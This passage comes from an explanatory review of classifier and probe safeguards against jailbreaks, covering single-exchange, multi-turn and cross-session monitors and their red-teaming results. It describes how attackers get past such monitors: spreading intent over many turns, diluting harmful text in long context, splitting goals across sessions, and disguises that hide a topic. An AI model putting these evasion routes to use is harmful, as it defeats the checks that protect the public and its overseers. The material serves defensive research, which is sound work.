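When it runs, the system uses a slightly different average, in which older tokens gradually count for less, so it has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16. The researchers tried several window lengths, and those much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens worked worse.

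#### Why a harmless opening should stay harmless

Each exchange in the training data has a single label, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same ordinary chemistry question. The one that continues harmlessly is labeled 0, and the one that turns into a request for a weapon is labeled 1.

If training compares every token's score with the label of the exchange, the shared opening gets conflicting labels. The probe can reduce its total error only by giving the opening a probability of 0.5, though nothing in it is harmful. That would be a reasonable forecast of how the exchange will end, but a system that stops replies as soon as the score is high needs one that measures whether anything harmful has happened yet.

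Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving the tokens unequal weight. The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = the sum, for *t* from 16 to *T*, of *q*(*t*) × (error of σ(*m*(*t*)) against *y*)

where *y* is the label of the exchange and *T* is its length. The weights are a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

*q*(*t*) = exp(*m*(*t*)/*τ*) / (the sum of exp(*m*(*u*)/*τ*) over all positions *u* from 16 to *T*)

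Positions that the probe scores as very likely harmful get large weights, and those it scores as very likely harmless get almost none. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

The following invented example has four positions in an exchange labeled "harmful". The first two belong to a harmless opening. The error is cross-entropy, the usual measure for probabilities, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

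| Position | Averaged logit | Error against "harmful" | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opening) | −3 | 3.05 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 2 (opening) | −2 | 2.13 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.118 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.874 | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the average error would be 1.38, and 93% of it would come from the opening, so training would push the probe to rate the opening as suspicious. With the softmax weights, the error is 0.10, and most of it comes from the last two positions, so training mainly pushes the probe to become more certain once the harm has appeared.

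The same weights increase the penalty for false alarms. Suppose a harmless exchange has averaged logits of −3, −2, 3 and −2. The third logit is a false alarm, and its position gets 98% of the weight. The total error is about 3.0, compared with 0.84 if every position counted equally. The larger penalty is appropriate for a system that monitors a reply as the model writes it, because a single false alarm is enough to end the reply.

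The probe did worst with neither the averaging nor the softmax weights, better with either one, and best with both. The combination also beat gradually shifting training towards the highest score so far, which is the method Anthropic had used for its 2025 reply classifier.

#### How well the probe did

The researchers ran this test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts were not in the training data. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, fewer than against the cascade's small first-stage classifier but slightly more than against the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

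These results probably overstate how well all three classifiers work, though. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point, even if the harmful part had already appeared. The attacks were also old and aimed at other systems, and an attacker who could test ideas against the probe might find weaknesses that this collection doesn't cover.

The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the other classifiers did, so it may rely more on topic. That would be a serious fault in a classifier that made the final decision, but it matters much less in a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

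### Classifiers that make different mistakes

The probe also helped in the second stage. When the researchers averaged its logit with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's, fewer attacks succeeded than against either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped much less, even though that combination takes more compute to run.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps less when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If the error in each score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the error in the average has a variance of (1 + *ρ*)/2. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 0.95, so the second classifier adds almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 0.65.

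Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges. The two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the training examples probably don't explain the difference.

The capability gap is a likely reason. A disguise that confuses the external classifier may not confuse the protected model, whose activations the probe uses. But the probe can only multiply and add, so it can't work through a complicated case as a full language model can. The measured correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

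In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage then computes

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. In one exchange, a disguise misleads the external classifier into giving a logit of −1, but the probe gives 3. The final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.20, and the system refuses. In another, the user asks a harmless question about viruses. The probe gives 3, but the external classifier confidently gives −5. The final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.60, and the system answers. Combining the two scores can therefore correct some of the classifier's misses and some of the probe's false alarms.

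The researchers tuned the weights for each pair of classifiers on the same attacks they used to test the pair, which normally makes a result look too good. This probably made little difference here, because weighting the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier equally worked nearly as well.

The external classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores as harmless, so the ensemble misses any attack that keeps the probe's score low.

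### How much the red-teaming can establish

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but it did not produce sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Relative compute | Refusals in production |
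|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts behind the rates in the fourth column are too small to support Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the final system is the most robust of the four. One more successful attack on that system would have doubled its rate to about 0.010, making it worse than the two systems before it.

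The 95% intervals are a standard calculation from the counts, assuming that successes occur independently and at a constant rate. All four intervals overlap. If the final system were exactly as easy to beat as the original pair, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. For the single exchange classifier, that probability is about 25%.

Combining the results for the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A difference this large in favour of the newer systems would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. So it is fairly likely that judging whole exchanges made the systems harder to beat, though we can't tell from the data which of the three is hardest.

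The four campaigns also took place under different conditions. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the largest bounty to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier or more rewarding, which counts in favour of the newer systems. But the protected models also changed, and attackers may have learned better methods from earlier campaigns. The hours are partly self-reported, and the number of queries measures effort only roughly, since one person may send thousands of automated variations while another thinks for a day and sends ten.

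#### Cost and refusals

The reduction in computation is much more certain. The final system needed about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. In the cascade, the second stage used about 23% of the 27.8 units, or 6.4 units, to check a tenth of traffic. At the same rate, checking 5.5% would take about 3.5 units, which is all the computation the final system used, so the probe adds almost nothing.

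How much the new system reduced refusals depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. However, their version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new architecture accounts for only a small part of that fall. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Anthropic measured its rate in December 2025 by running the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic without letting them block anything.

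As with the 2025 classifiers, the rate of mistakes on scientific questions can be higher than the average. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model. The question soon got a normal answer again. Anthropic had made Fable 5's filters unusually strict because of the model's hacking abilities, so this doesn't contradict the 0.05% measured on an earlier model.

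Anthropic's testing also showed that software errors can defeat a good classifier. The red-teamers found jailbreaks that worked only because of infrastructure bugs, like the error in 2025 that let through tokens after the classifier had flagged them. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system from end to end.

### OpenAI's first tier looks for a topic

OpenAI also follows a check that uses little compute with one that uses more, but its first check has an easier task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that detect whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects, whatever the user wants to do with the answer. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to the second tier. There, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about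 where a reply falls in OpenAI's written classification of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high.

Topic is easier to judge than intent, and a cover story usually leaves the topic unchanged. A question about growing a virus is about biology whether the user claims to be a nurse, a novelist or a student. The first tier can therefore ignore most cover stories and leave them to the model that reasons, but it is weak against disguises that hide the topic. Anthropic trained its probe to find harmful exchanges, including disguised ones, so the probe is meant to handle more of the problem at the first stage.

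A first tier that flags conversations by topic also sends a lot of legitimate work to the second tier. That may be manageable on a general chat service, but for a security company or a university biology department, nearly every conversation would need the more resource-intensive check.

OpenAI introduced another safeguard for higher-risk uses with two of its GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers monitor the protected model's activations as it writes, much like Anthropic's probe. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The reply continues if the check finds nothing harmful. A false alarm then makes the user wait briefly, whereas in the 2025 version of Anthropic's system it ended the reply.

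OpenAI also trains the assistant's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The reasoning is the same as for Anthropic's ensemble, but here it applies to the protected model as well as the checks around it.

### What outside testers found

OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms to attack GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could find out which stage had blocked a request. To qualify, a jailbreak had to produce help that OpenAI's policy forbids without making the model much less capable. None of the firms found one that qualified. OpenAI also ran its own searches, with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, and found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits. The company says it has added protections against them.

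Those results come from OpenAI, which chose the firms and set the criteria. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's system, but don't report what these testers found.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer system also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. The test counted the assistant's refusals together with the classifiers' blocks, so it can't show how much the classifiers contributed.

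A later test did separate the classifiers from the assistant. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off the classifiers around an early version of its next flagship, and the assistant then rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated assistant that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

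The episode is one test on one kind of request, but it is direct evidence that separate safeguards can make up for each other's failures. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was worse at refusing than its predecessor, yet the production system still blocked the requests. The weakness was probably not limited to this test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which says the company adjusted the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

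## How can harm built up over a conversation be detected?

An exchange classifier can judge a reply in light of the request that produced it, but a user can spread a harmful purpose over several exchanges. Suppose a guard gives each message a risk score and flags any message that reaches 3.0. Three messages that score 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3 would all pass. A guard that added up the scores would flag the third message, which brings the total to 3.5.

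Adding up scores can block innocent conversations, because their scores accumulate too. A nurse who asks eight questions about overdoses, each scoring 0.4, reaches a total of 3.2 and gets blocked at the eighth.

| Rule | Three messages with a shared harmful purpose | The nurse's eight questions | Outcome with a threshold of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.3 | 0.4 | Passes both |
| Average score | 1.17 | 0.4 | Passes both |
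| Sum of scores | 3.5 | 3.2 | Blocks both |
| One new score for the whole transcript | Depends on what the messages say together | Depends on what the messages say together | Could block the first and pass the second |

Lowering the threshold for the highest score to 1.3 would separate these two conversations, but it would also block every isolated message that scores 1.3, and most of those lead to nothing harmful. Rereading the transcript is the only one of the four rules that accounts for how the messages relate to one another. It also takes the most compute, and guard models are rather bad at it.

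### Adding up scores more carefully

Some operators can't run a language model for every check, so they need a formula that works on simple scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) presents one for proxies, which are programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect the traffic. The proxy searches each message for several categories of suspicious phrases, and each matching category adds between 0.2 and 0.5 to the message's score.

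Corll first shows why averaging fails. If every message scores *s*, any weighted average of the scores is also *s*, however long the conversation runs. An average can never exceed the highest single score, so it can't catch a conversation in which every message stays below the threshold. His own formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = highest message score + 0.45 × (share of messages that match a pattern) + 0.15 × (number of categories beyond the first)

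The proxy adds one bonus when scores keep rising and another when messages repeat one another. It blocks the conversation when the total reaches 0.7. If one message in four matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the conversation continues. If all four match with a score of 0.5, the total is 0.95, so the proxy blocks it.

The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless ones. However, Corll had built nearly all the attacks from sentences that fit the same categories the proxy searches for. On two other datasets, where attackers used innocuous language and escalated gradually, the formula caught none of the attacks. Corll thinks no system that matches phrases can catch attacks of this kind.

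The formula also doesn't accumulate much, because it uses the share of messages that match rather than their number. A conversation of 20 matching messages scores the same as one of four. For the same reason, a first message that matches even a 0.3 category would score 0.75 by itself and be blocked immediately. The test couldn't reveal this because all its harmless chats had at least three user messages.

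Another way to protect the nurse is to subtract a baseline before adding. Corll mentions a method of this kind, CUSUM, which engineers use to detect a change in a series of measurements. In its usual form, the running total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *s*(*t*) − *k*)

where *s*(*t*) is the score of the latest message and *k* is the baseline. With *k* at 0.5, the nurse's total stays at zero, while the three harmful messages bring it to 0.7, 1.2 and 2.0. An alarm at 2.0 would then separate them. But a toxicologist whose questions average 0.7 gains 0.2 with each one and sets off the alarm at the tenth.

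No choice of *k* fixes this entirely, because the scores aren't independent pieces of evidence. Someone whose work led them to ask nine questions about poisons would probably ask a tenth, so the tenth adds almost no evidence about the person's purpose, but a sum still counts its score in full.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, try to add judgement to the sum. A language model rates each message from 1 to 5, a second check looks for harmful intent in the conversation so far, and a third considers whether an earlier reply might have helped someone do harm. If *R* is the rating of the current message and *M* combines the verdicts of the other two checks from the previous turn, the score is

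*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *M*

The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns in a row. It gives the conversation history full weight when the current message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and no weight when the message looks blatantly harmful (*R* = 5), because the history is not needed in that case. The assistant answers under safety constraints if the score is medium and refuses if it is high.

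Ma and colleagues tested this on two small open models with two automated methods of multi-turn attack. The attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without the defence and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with it. More than 70% of the attacks triggered their first refusal only at the second turn or later. A defence built for single messages, applied to each turn separately, cut one method's success rate to about 3% but left the other's at 24% to 67%. So some multi-turn attacks contain a turn that is detectable on its own, and a benchmark with many such attacks will make any defence look better than it is.

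The system raised refusals of harmless questions on XSTest by only 2.8 percentage points. But XSTest consists of single questions, so it can't show how often innocent conversations build up a high score. Such false alarms matter more than usual here because after one refusal the system refuses everything else in the conversation, and the nurse would have to start a new one. Ma and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, for services where letting an attacker rephrase is worse than annoying an honest user.

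### Why rereading the transcript works poorly

A guard model that receives the whole transcript at every turn has all the evidence, but the amount of text it must process grows quickly. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of 40 exchanges contains 20,000 tokens, but a guard that starts from the beginning each time has processed 410,000 by the end. The operator can avoid most of this repeated processing by storing the guard's intermediate results between turns, but must then keep them in memory for every open conversation.

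Another option, which takes less compute, is to give the guard only the last few turns of the transcript. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Guard | F1, full transcript | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
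| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with more of the conversation. Truncating the conversation doesn't solve the problem either, because half the jailbreaks had seven or more turns and the longest had 49. A five-turn window drops whatever the user established earlier, so anyone who spreads a harmful purpose over more turns than the window covers will get past it.

Longer transcripts don't help, probably because the harmful content is diluted. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length. They tested 15 guards, counting the strict and lenient settings of one model as two. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66% to 15%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers, held up best, falling from 84% to 69%.

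To test whether length alone caused the loss, Chen and colleagues also filled the text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from the shrinking share of harmful text. In the six guards they examined, attention to the harmful passage (roughly, how much weight the model gives those words when classifying the text) fell by a factor of three to five, and the preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. Showing the guards only the harmful passage raised recall from 48% to 70%, while showing them an equally short piece of the neutral text lowered it to 24%.

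One remedy is to split the text into chunks and check each separately, so that a harmful passage makes up a larger share of what the guard reads. With settings adapted to the text's length, this improved the six guards' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks. But checking many chunks creates more chances for a false alarm, as does trying many decoders on one message.

Chunking also works only if some chunk is harmful by itself. That was true in the main experiments, where each unsafe text contained one complete harmful passage. When a harmful purpose is spread across a conversation, chunking separates the pieces that the guard needs to connect. For a guard that simply reads text, no passage length works well for both problems, because it needs short passages to keep harmful content from being diluted and long ones to recognize a purpose that is spread out.

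### Keeping a summary of the conversation

A monitor can escape this choice if it keeps a compact record and updates it after every message. Albrethsen and colleagues, who work for the security company Highflame, built DeepContext this way. A small encoder turns each user message into an embedding, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combines it with what came before. The memory is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the network updates each of them as

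*h*(*t*) = (1 − *g*) × *h*(*t* − 1) + *g* × *c*(*t*)

Here *c*(*t*) is the new content and *g*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that it replaces. If *g* were always 0.2, the first message would retain about 11% of its weight after ten more messages. The trained network computes *g* at each step, so it can learn to preserve important early evidence, but it may not. A final classifier receives both the memory and the latest embedding, so one blatantly harmful message can still trigger it.

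DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84 on the same 1,010 conversations, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine competitors. It took 19 milliseconds per turn, because it never rereads earlier text. Its recall of 83% and precision of 86% imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%, a rate that would produce many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Albrethsen and colleagues compared their own product with others, and they trained it on different conversations from some of the same collections they used for testing. The jailbreaks and harmless conversations came from entirely different collections, and the median jailbreak had seven turns while the median harmless conversation had four. Part of a monitor's score could therefore come from recognising long conversations or the style of a particular dataset rather than harmful intent.

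Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, show how large this effect can be. They treat a conversation as a path through embedding space, where each message is a point **v**. From the path they calculate features such as

path length = the sum of the distances between successive points

directness = (distance from the first point to the last) / (path length)

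For example, a conversation that moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and on to (6, 8) has a path length of 10 and a directness of 1. One that moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and back has the same path length but a directness of 0. Somebody steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject may leave a recognisable path before any message looks dangerous. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 attacks with an automated method that escalates gradually, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the path whether an attack had succeeded.

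The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99, almost entirely because of conversation length. Every failed attack ran for the full eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 with all six turns and did no better than chance with only four.

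The path therefore contains some early information, but the evidence that it could protect anyone is weak. The study compares successful attacks with failed ones and includes no harmless conversations, whereas a monitor needs to tell attackers from harmless users such as nurses. About three in ten of the conversations that the classifiers labelled as successful attacks were successful. Equalising the length also removed most of the successful attacks. By the paper's percentages, about 5,240 attacks succeeded, and only about 640 of those, roughly an eighth, lasted six turns. Ozmen and Majumdar used a single attack method and one automated judge. They found and disclosed the length problem themselves, and their advice to report results with and without equal lengths would be worth following for every monitor in this section.

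### Inferring the purpose from both ends

Another approach asks a language model to state the user's purpose instead of keeping a numerical record. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, do this twice. Before the assistant answers, a model infers the intention behind the request and decides whether to refuse. If the request passes, the assistant writes its reply, and the model then infers from the reply what intentions could have produced it. The user receives the reply only if it passes this second check.

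The second inference, the backward check, helps catch requests that hide their purpose well. Tong and colleagues found that requests relying on personas mostly passed the forward check but were caught by the backward check, because the persona disguised the request and the harmful material still appeared in the answer. The forward check caught most attacks of several other kinds. With some methods, many attempts passed both checks, but the replies were harmless because the disguise had weakened the request.

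| Protected model | Successful attacks, no defence | Best of seven other defences | Bidirectional inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.4% | 19.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.7% | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures are for 144 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, so the last column represents two, one and zero successes. Against two automated multi-turn methods, the defence cut attack success rates on the two Llama models from 13–50% to 2% or less.

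In Tong and colleagues' formulas, though, the forward check receives only the current request and the backward check only the current reply. Earlier turns can still influence the verdict, because the assistant had them when writing the reply, but only to the extent that the reply reveals them. The method should therefore work when a conversation ends in an openly harmful answer, but it has much less evidence when each answer is harmless on its own and the harm comes from combining them.

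It is also unclear how many honest users the two checks would block. Tong and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but report no test on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where a model told to look for hidden intentions is most likely to infer them wrongly.

### Choosing the turn at which to stop

Monitoring a conversation also requires choosing when to intervene, which isn't an issue with a single message. A monitor that stops a nurse at the second question because the subject is alarming refuses on little evidence, but if it waits until the purpose is unmistakable, an attacker may already have all the information they wanted.

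*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the right moment to block as the first turn, *t*\*, at which delivering the assistant's reply would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful goal. Before *t*\*, the information is incomplete and blocking mostly hurts people with innocent aims, while blocking after *t*\* is too late. The paper sets *t*\* to infinity for harmless conversations because they never reach that point.

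This definition explains why their monitor, TurnGate, reads the pending reply. Two users can send the same questions and get different answers. If the assistant offers only general remarks, the user has gained nothing dangerous and the conversation can go on, whereas a detailed answer might supply the last of the information needed to cause harm. A monitor that reads only the requests cannot tell these cases apart. TurnGate therefore receives the conversation so far, the latest request and the finished reply, and either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. Ma and colleagues' system also evaluates replies, but only after the user has received them, so it can flag a harmful reply only at the next turn.

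#### Labelling the turns

Training such a monitor requires conversations in which *t*\* is known. Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) from 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless ones, half in chemistry and half in cybersecurity. For each harmful goal, an automated attacker questioned a commercial model and adapted its questions to the answers. After every reply, an evaluator model judged whether the information collected so far was sufficient for the goal. The conversation ended at the first turn where the evaluator judged it sufficient, and that turn was labeled *t*\*. A second model then checked that the information was sufficient at that turn but not one turn earlier.

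The same program also held conversations pursuing the harmless goals, which shared the technical vocabulary of the harmful ones. It held 20 conversations for each goal, so the dataset has 8,000 with harmful goals and 8,000 with harmless ones. All 20 conversations for a goal stay in the same part of the data, so no test goal appears in training.

The labels are estimates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that how much information is sufficient depends on what the person already knows, and that another evaluator might set a different threshold. An expert may need only the last piece, in which case the real *t*\* comes earlier than the label.

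#### Rewarding good timing

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B that outputs a single token, for pass or block. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the labelled turns, giving more weight to decisions with larger consequences, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each decision:

| Decision | Before *t*\* | At *t*\* | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Large loss if harm gets through | Reward |
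| Block | Penalty that can shrink as *t*\* approaches | Reward | Penalty |

In one version of the scoring, an early block at turn *n* gets partial credit of *n*/*t*\*, where *t*\* is the turn at which the harm would be complete. If *t*\* is 5, blocking at turn 4 scores 0.8 and blocking at turn 1 scores 0.2. Training also credits earlier decisions with later rewards, because a block gives up any reward the remaining turns would have brought.

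The comparison included the lightweight sequential monitor, which Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025 for tasks split into harmless-looking parts. Shen and colleagues implemented it with a language model that receives the list of the user's requests so far at every turn. The model estimates the probability that the requests together serve a malicious goal, and blocks if the estimate is above 0.5. It needs no special training and does not read the replies to those requests.

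| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful ones stopped at *t*\* | Stopped earlier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 89.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 83.1% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 told to judge the exchange, with history | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
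| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time. Only one untrained monitor in the full comparison stopped more, and it also blocked nearly 98% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 let nearly every conversation through, harmful or not. The sequential monitor's results depended heavily on the model it used. With GPT-5.2, it caught more than half the attacks but also blocked over a third of the harmless conversations. A different threshold would have changed that balance, but the comparison used only one.

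TurnGate's timing is less exact than its definition of *t*\* suggests. It picked the right turn in half of the harmful conversations it stopped. Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the right turn. Judging by their partial credit, the early blocks came slightly less than halfway to *t*\* on average. An operator needn't mind stopping a real attacker early, but early blocks show that the monitor acts on thin evidence, which can also lead it to block harmless conversations. It blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations, though these were deliberately difficult and Shen and colleagues report no rate for ordinary traffic.

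The table gives less support to reading the reply than one might expect. GPT-5.2 missed far fewer attacks when it saw only the requests than when it also saw the reply, probably because in that second setup it was told to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, rather than where the whole conversation was heading. The argument for reading replies is sound, but how much they contributed to TurnGate's results is unknown because the published comparisons don't include a version trained without them.

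Labels for individual turns don't automatically help either. In Shen and colleagues' results, a model trained on turn labels without the extra weighting missed 73.8% of attacks and had a lower combined score than the model trained on whole-conversation labels (0.361 against 0.568). This contradicts their statement that the whole-conversation model did worse than turn-level training "across the board". Most turns in the data are labeled "pass", so an unweighted model probably learns to pass nearly everything.

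#### New subjects and persistent attackers

A monitor trained on chemistry conversations missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% for a monitor trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity monitor missed 41% of harmful chemistry conversations, compared with 12% for the chemistry monitor, and it passed only 74% of harmless ones, compared with 97%. A monitor that misses two to three times as many harmful conversations outside its subject needs training data for each subject it covers, although Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate. Each monitor also passed more harmless conversations in its own subject (93% in cybersecurity and 97% in chemistry) than the combined monitor did overall, so an operator might do better with several narrow monitors than one broad one.

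Some of what TurnGate learned carried over to other settings. It reduced successful attacks in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks. The exceptions were economic harm and one benchmark's malware and hacking category. It also helped when the protected model was Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2, and against a different automated attacker.

The hardest test let the attacker respond to the monitor by retreating after a block and trying another route. With up to five attempts per goal, the attacker achieved 26% of its goals against TurnGate. With 25 attempts, the figure was just under 68%, compared with about 77% for a monitor that infers intentions from the conversation and the latest request. A persistent attacker can learn from each block, but a monitor that judges each attempt separately can't use earlier blocks to stop later attempts. TurnGate and the other monitors here use information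 from only a single conversation. An operator could make blocks count against the account.

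## What if the parts arrive in separate conversations?

The monitors in the previous section all lose their record when the user opens a new conversation. Decomposition means dividing one harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. If someone asks about each part in a separate conversation, no single transcript contains the goal, and a monitor that receives one transcript at a time can't detect it.

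A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would still give the same text the same score whoever sends it. Suppose one person in a million has a harmful goal that requires the answers to three questions, and 1% of other people ask each question for ordinary reasons. Among a million users, about 10,000 ask the first question, and only about one of them has the harmful goal. But if harmless people choose their questions independently, only about one in a million of them (0.01³) asks all three. A user who has asked all three is then about as likely to have the harmful goal as not.

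Real questions aren't independent, as in the toxicologist example from the previous section, so the combination is weaker evidence than in the invented case. But it still provides evidence that can't be found in any one conversation. To use it, a defender has to store past requests, find the ones that may belong with a new request, and judge them together.

### Why better models add to the risk

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, argue that this problem can grow as models improve, even if nobody teaches them anything forbidden. They compare two probabilities. *R* is the probability that a model's answers to *k* permitted questions combine into something forbidden. *R*\* is the same probability for answers drawn from the distribution that the model learns to imitate in training. They prove that

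|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

where Δ is the excess loss, a measure of how far the model still is from a perfect imitation. With five questions and a Δ of 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by up to 0.5. With a Δ of 0.004, they can differ by at most 0.1. If *R*\* is 0.6, the better model's risk must therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.7, while the worse model's could be as low as 0.1.

If the training data lacks the ingredients for some forbidden result, *R*\* is low, and a better model's risk must be low too. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that risk always rises with a model's ability.

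In an experiment that divided 600 harmful goals into questions, larger models in two families generally gave answers that were more useful for the goal once combined. The eight models tested refused only 3.2% of the questions outright, so the assistant's own refusals offer little protection. However, the graders were language models, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they gave even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an average of 0.85. Convincing, specific answers score higher on this scale, but a high score doesn't establish that they would work. The experiment also didn't measure how much dividing the goal helped compared with asking directly.

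### Searching for a shared purpose

The semantic codebook described earlier links requests whose embeddings are close together, so it mostly finds requests on the same subject. Questions about home printing and resale websites are on different subjects, yet both could help someone sell fake concert tickets. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a retriever to treat questions as close when they serve the same goal. A retriever is a model that searches a store of texts for the ones most relevant to a new text. Theirs started from MiniLM, a small embedding model with 22 million parameters.

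Each training step uses 256 goals and two questions from each. For a matching pair, *x* and *x*′, training reduces

loss = −log [exp(*s*(*x*, *x*′)/*τ*) / *Z*]

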